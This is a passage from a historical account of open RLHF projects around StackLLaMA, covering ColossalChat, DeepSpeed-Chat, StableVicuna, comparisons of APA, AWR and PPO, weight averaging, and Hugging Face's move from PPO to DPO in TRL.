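StackLLaMA was one of several open RLHF projects, and some of their developers claimed to be first. On 22 February 2023, two days before Meta announced LLaMA, Synced's *Open Source Solution Replicates ChatGPT Training Process* (2023) presented an open implementation of ChatGPT's training process from Colossal-AI, an open-source system for training large models. The implementation needed as little as 1.6 GB of GPU memory. Open code for RLHF was therefore available at least six weeks before StackLLaMA.

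The same developers announced ColossalChat on 29 March, a week before StackLLaMA. The announcement, Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023), calls Colossal-AI "the first to open source a complete RLHF pipeline" based on LLaMA. The release included a web demo, training code for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 104,000 examples in Chinese and English. The developers collected questions from social media, generated more with a language model, and spent about $900 on annotation. They trained the reward model on people's rankings of several outputs for the same prompt, which is closer to the big laboratories' method than StackLLaMA's use of votes.

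ColossalChat came out before StackLLaMA, so it has the better claim to being the first complete RLHF pipeline on LLaMA. Its developers claimed results comparable to ChatGPT's, but supported this with sample answers rather than a measured comparison.

Microsoft's DeepSpeed team followed with DeepSpeed-Chat, which DeepSpeed (2023) lists under 23 April. In August, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that the field still lacked an easily accessible pipeline covering all of RLHF. They knew of other systems, and timed their own against those from Hugging Face and Colossal-AI. Their claim was about speed, cost and ease of use. A single script took OPT-13B, an earlier Meta model, through all three stages in 13.6 hours on eight A100s, including 10.8 hours of reinforcement learning. In their tests on several GPUs, the reinforcement learning stage ran 1.4 to 10.5 times as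 fast as with Hugging Face's software.

Yao and colleagues' prices work out to about $4 per hour for each 80 GB A100 on Microsoft's cloud. At that rate, StackLLaMA's 20 hours of reinforcement learning on 24 GPUs would have cost roughly $1,900. The smaller run, also about 20 hours but on eight GPUs, would have cost roughly $640. Neither figure includes the failed runs.

On 28 April, Stability AI announced StableVicuna as the "AI World's First Open Source RLHF LLM Chatbot", though the text below the headline called it only the first large-scale one. Stability AI named TRL, trlX, DeepSpeed Chat and ColossalAI as existing frameworks, but said there was a lack of open models that had gone through both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF. StackLLaMA had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and for more than three weeks anyone with access to LLaMA had been able to assemble it. The claim therefore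 depends on a narrow reading of "chatbot" or "large-scale". StackLLaMA had 7 billion parameters and answered single questions in the style of a website, while StableVicuna had 13 billion and started from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for conversation.

"Open source" was also a loose description of all three projects, because they opened only their own additions to LLaMA, which was not fully open. Stability AI released StableVicuna as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, so users still had to apply to Meta for the original. ColossalChat's developers prohibited commercial use, partly because of LLaMA's licence.

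StableVicuna also relied heavily on votes. Its reward model used about 517,000 preferences from three datasets, about two-thirds of them from SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences. Like StackLLaMA's team, Stability AI used existing public judgements to make up for a shortage of paid ratings.

Public discussion of StackLLaMA is hard to find. One reader posted highlighted passages from the guide on a personal website. On a forum for users of laboratory instruments, someone who had started experimenting with the guide asked whether anyone else had tried training an assistant for chromatography. The clearest evidence of its influence comes from researchers who used its data.

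### A test bed for other methods

Singhal et al. and Santacroce et al. both built experiments on the StackLLaMA recipe. Zhu, Sharma et al. (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, used the recipe's prepared dataset to take LLaMA-7B through all three stages, again with LoRA adapters. They tested whether another algorithm could outperform PPO in the last stage.

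They compared three algorithms, all of which use the advantage, an estimate of how much better a particular token is than what the policy would do on average at that point. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable, within its limit on each update. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the policy to imitate its own earlier output, giving more weight to tokens with a higher advantage. Zhu and colleagues' own method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), calculates a target for each token:

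target probability = reference probability × e^(advantage/λ)

It then trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the logarithm of its own probability and the logarithm of the target. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the token's advantage is 0.05, the target is about 0.165 with λ at 0.1 and about 0.105 with λ at 1. A larger λ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as a larger β does in StackLLaMA. AWR has no fixed reference model, because it starts each round from the previous round's policy.

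Zhu and colleagues adjusted the settings so that the policies trained with APA, PPO and AWR drifted from the starting model by similar amounts, measured by KL divergence. This made the comparison fairer, since an algorithm can often gain reward by drifting further. APA quickly reached a higher reward than the other two. AWR was at least somewhat unstable at every setting they tried.

The reward came from the same model that the policies were trained against, so APA might only have been better at exploiting that model's flaws. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers, using the answer voters preferred as a reference. APA's answers won more often than those of PPO or the fine-tuned model. This result is more convincing than a judgement based on appearance alone, because GPT-4 could check the content against the reference.

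PPO's disadvantage may have come partly from how it applies the KL penalty. In further experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that PPO without the penalty learned from samples about as efficiently as APA, but gained less reward for the same drift.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) also used TRL, PPO and LoRA to train LLaMA-7B to answer Stack Exchange questions. They adapted their code from Hugging Face's March 2023 tutorial on 20-billion-parameter models, so their work is better evidence of TRL's usefulness than of StackLLaMA's.

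Their aim was to let users choose between competing preferences after training. They took two ready-made reward models, trained a separate policy on each, and averaged the policies' weights:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Here λ sets the second policy's share of the mixture. If a weight is 0.2 in the first policy and 0.6 in the second, a λ of 0.25 gives 0.3. Changing λ produces a new mixture without more training.

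Rame and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two policies, which could easily have ruined their performance, produced mixtures that earned higher rewards than a straight line between the two policies' rewards would predict. The mixtures also matched a policy trained on the average of the two rewards. But they were scored only by the same reward models used in training, and the policies wrote just 16 to 32 tokens per answer. This limit kept them from padding their answers, but it is far too short for most Stack Exchange questions.

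In 2023, Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra counted the Stack Exchange preferences among the few open datasets for RLHF. Lambert had helped make StackLLaMA, but the other studies support this assessment. Zhu et al., Singhal et al. and Santacroce et al. all trained new policies on Stack Exchange preferences, and none started from StackLLaMA's final model.

### Demonstration and reproduction

In March 2024, Shengyi Huang and colleagues reproduced results that OpenAI had reported for using RLHF to train models to summarise text. They used models of several sizes and four random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the tokens the policy samples.

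Huang and colleagues' work was a stricter reproduction than StackLLaMA because it had a published result to match. If their models had failed to improve as OpenAI's had, readers would have known something was wrong. They also tested several model sizes, so they had to reproduce a trend, which is harder to do by luck than matching a single number.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds showed how much the results varied by chance. For example, PPO might beat the fine-tuned model by four percentage points in one run, but three more runs might give differences of −3, +1 and −2 points. The average difference across the four runs is zero, so publishing only the first would have presented a chance result as an improvement.

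StackLLaMA's team had no earlier result to match because it combined a new base model with an unusual source of preferences. Others can rerun the scripts and compare their reward model's accuracy with Hugging Face's 67%, but Hugging Face published no measurement of the gain from reinforcement learning that they could try to reproduce.

### How DPO removed two stages

In August 2023, four months after StackLLaMA, Hugging Face published a tutorial on applying DPO to Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, using the same Stack Exchange data. According to the description of the resulting model, *Stack-Llama-2*, the team first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions and answers, then trained it with DPO, using the fine-tuned model as the reference. This two-step process removed the separate reward model and the PPO loop.

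DPO can do this because its loss has the same form as the one StackLLaMA used for its reward model:

loss = −ln σ(β(d₁ − d₂))

For each answer, d is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's. The preferred answer has d₁ and the other has d₂. In effect, the change in an answer's probability replaces the reward model's score.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both d values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, d₁ becomes 0.69, d₂ becomes −0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The policy has learned the preference from the pair, without generating an answer or receiving a score.

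Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that DPO solves the same problem as KL-penalized RLHF. DPO trains on existing answers, so it doesn't have to generate new ones during training. Yao and colleagues estimated that generation accounted for only about 20% of the computation in their reinforcement learning stage but could take up much of the time, because the model has to run once for every new token. DPO also avoids the generation settings that can turn PPO's KL penalty into a bonus.

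The disadvantage of DPO is that the policy gets no feedback on its own answers. If it develops a fault that human writers rarely show, the stored pairs may not correct it. DPO also doesn't fix the weaknesses of votes, and Singhal and colleagues found that answers still grew longer with it. Hugging Face repeated the earlier warnings about incorrect answers and copied text. The new model was simpler to train, but Hugging Face's description doesn't compare it with StackLLaMA, so the release doesn't show that it gave better answers.

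Later experiments found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data brought larger gains, of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. This suggests that replacing the Stack Exchange votes used as preference data might have helped StackLLaMA more than replacing PPO.

DPO nonetheless spread widely. Lambert's textbook dates the method's release to May 2023 and describes a delay while people worked out which data and settings to use, including surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released that October, started a run of popular models trained with DPO or its variants, including Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct. Hugging Face's tutorial was an early example of the shift to DPO, coming out two months before Zephyr-β.

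By spring 2024, PPO had become one option among several, and *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) used "preference fine-tuning" as a general term for training on preference data, whether with reinforcement learning, DPO or another loss function.

### From featured example to old reference

TRL changed in the same direction. An older Hugging Face introduction to the library describes tools for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, the three stages used in StackLLaMA. *Examples*, in the documentation for version 0.9.3, lists the StackLLaMA scripts among research projects that are "less maintained but can be used as a reference".

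That label was not a judgement on PPO, which still had a maintained example using film reviews. Hugging Face had also put the scripts for StackLLaMA's DPO successor in the research projects folder. Both projects were demonstrations built around a particular model and dataset, and they would have needed continued work to keep running as the library changed.

By late 2026, StackLLaMA was no longer among TRL's examples. The TRL 1.x version of Hugging Face's *Examples* lists 44, none of which uses PPO. Nineteen have names that include GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. Many of the 44 involve tasks where a program can check success, such as solving mathematics problems or playing Sudoku and Wordle, so they don't need a reward model trained on human preferences.

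DPO still has its own page in Hugging Face's documentation (*DPO Trainer*) and a basic training script that users can run with one command. Newcomers who learn from TRL's examples will no longer encounter PPO, though the lack of an example doesn't prove that TRL has dropped the algorithm. Rerunning StackLLaMA's original scripts will probably require a 2023 version of TRL.
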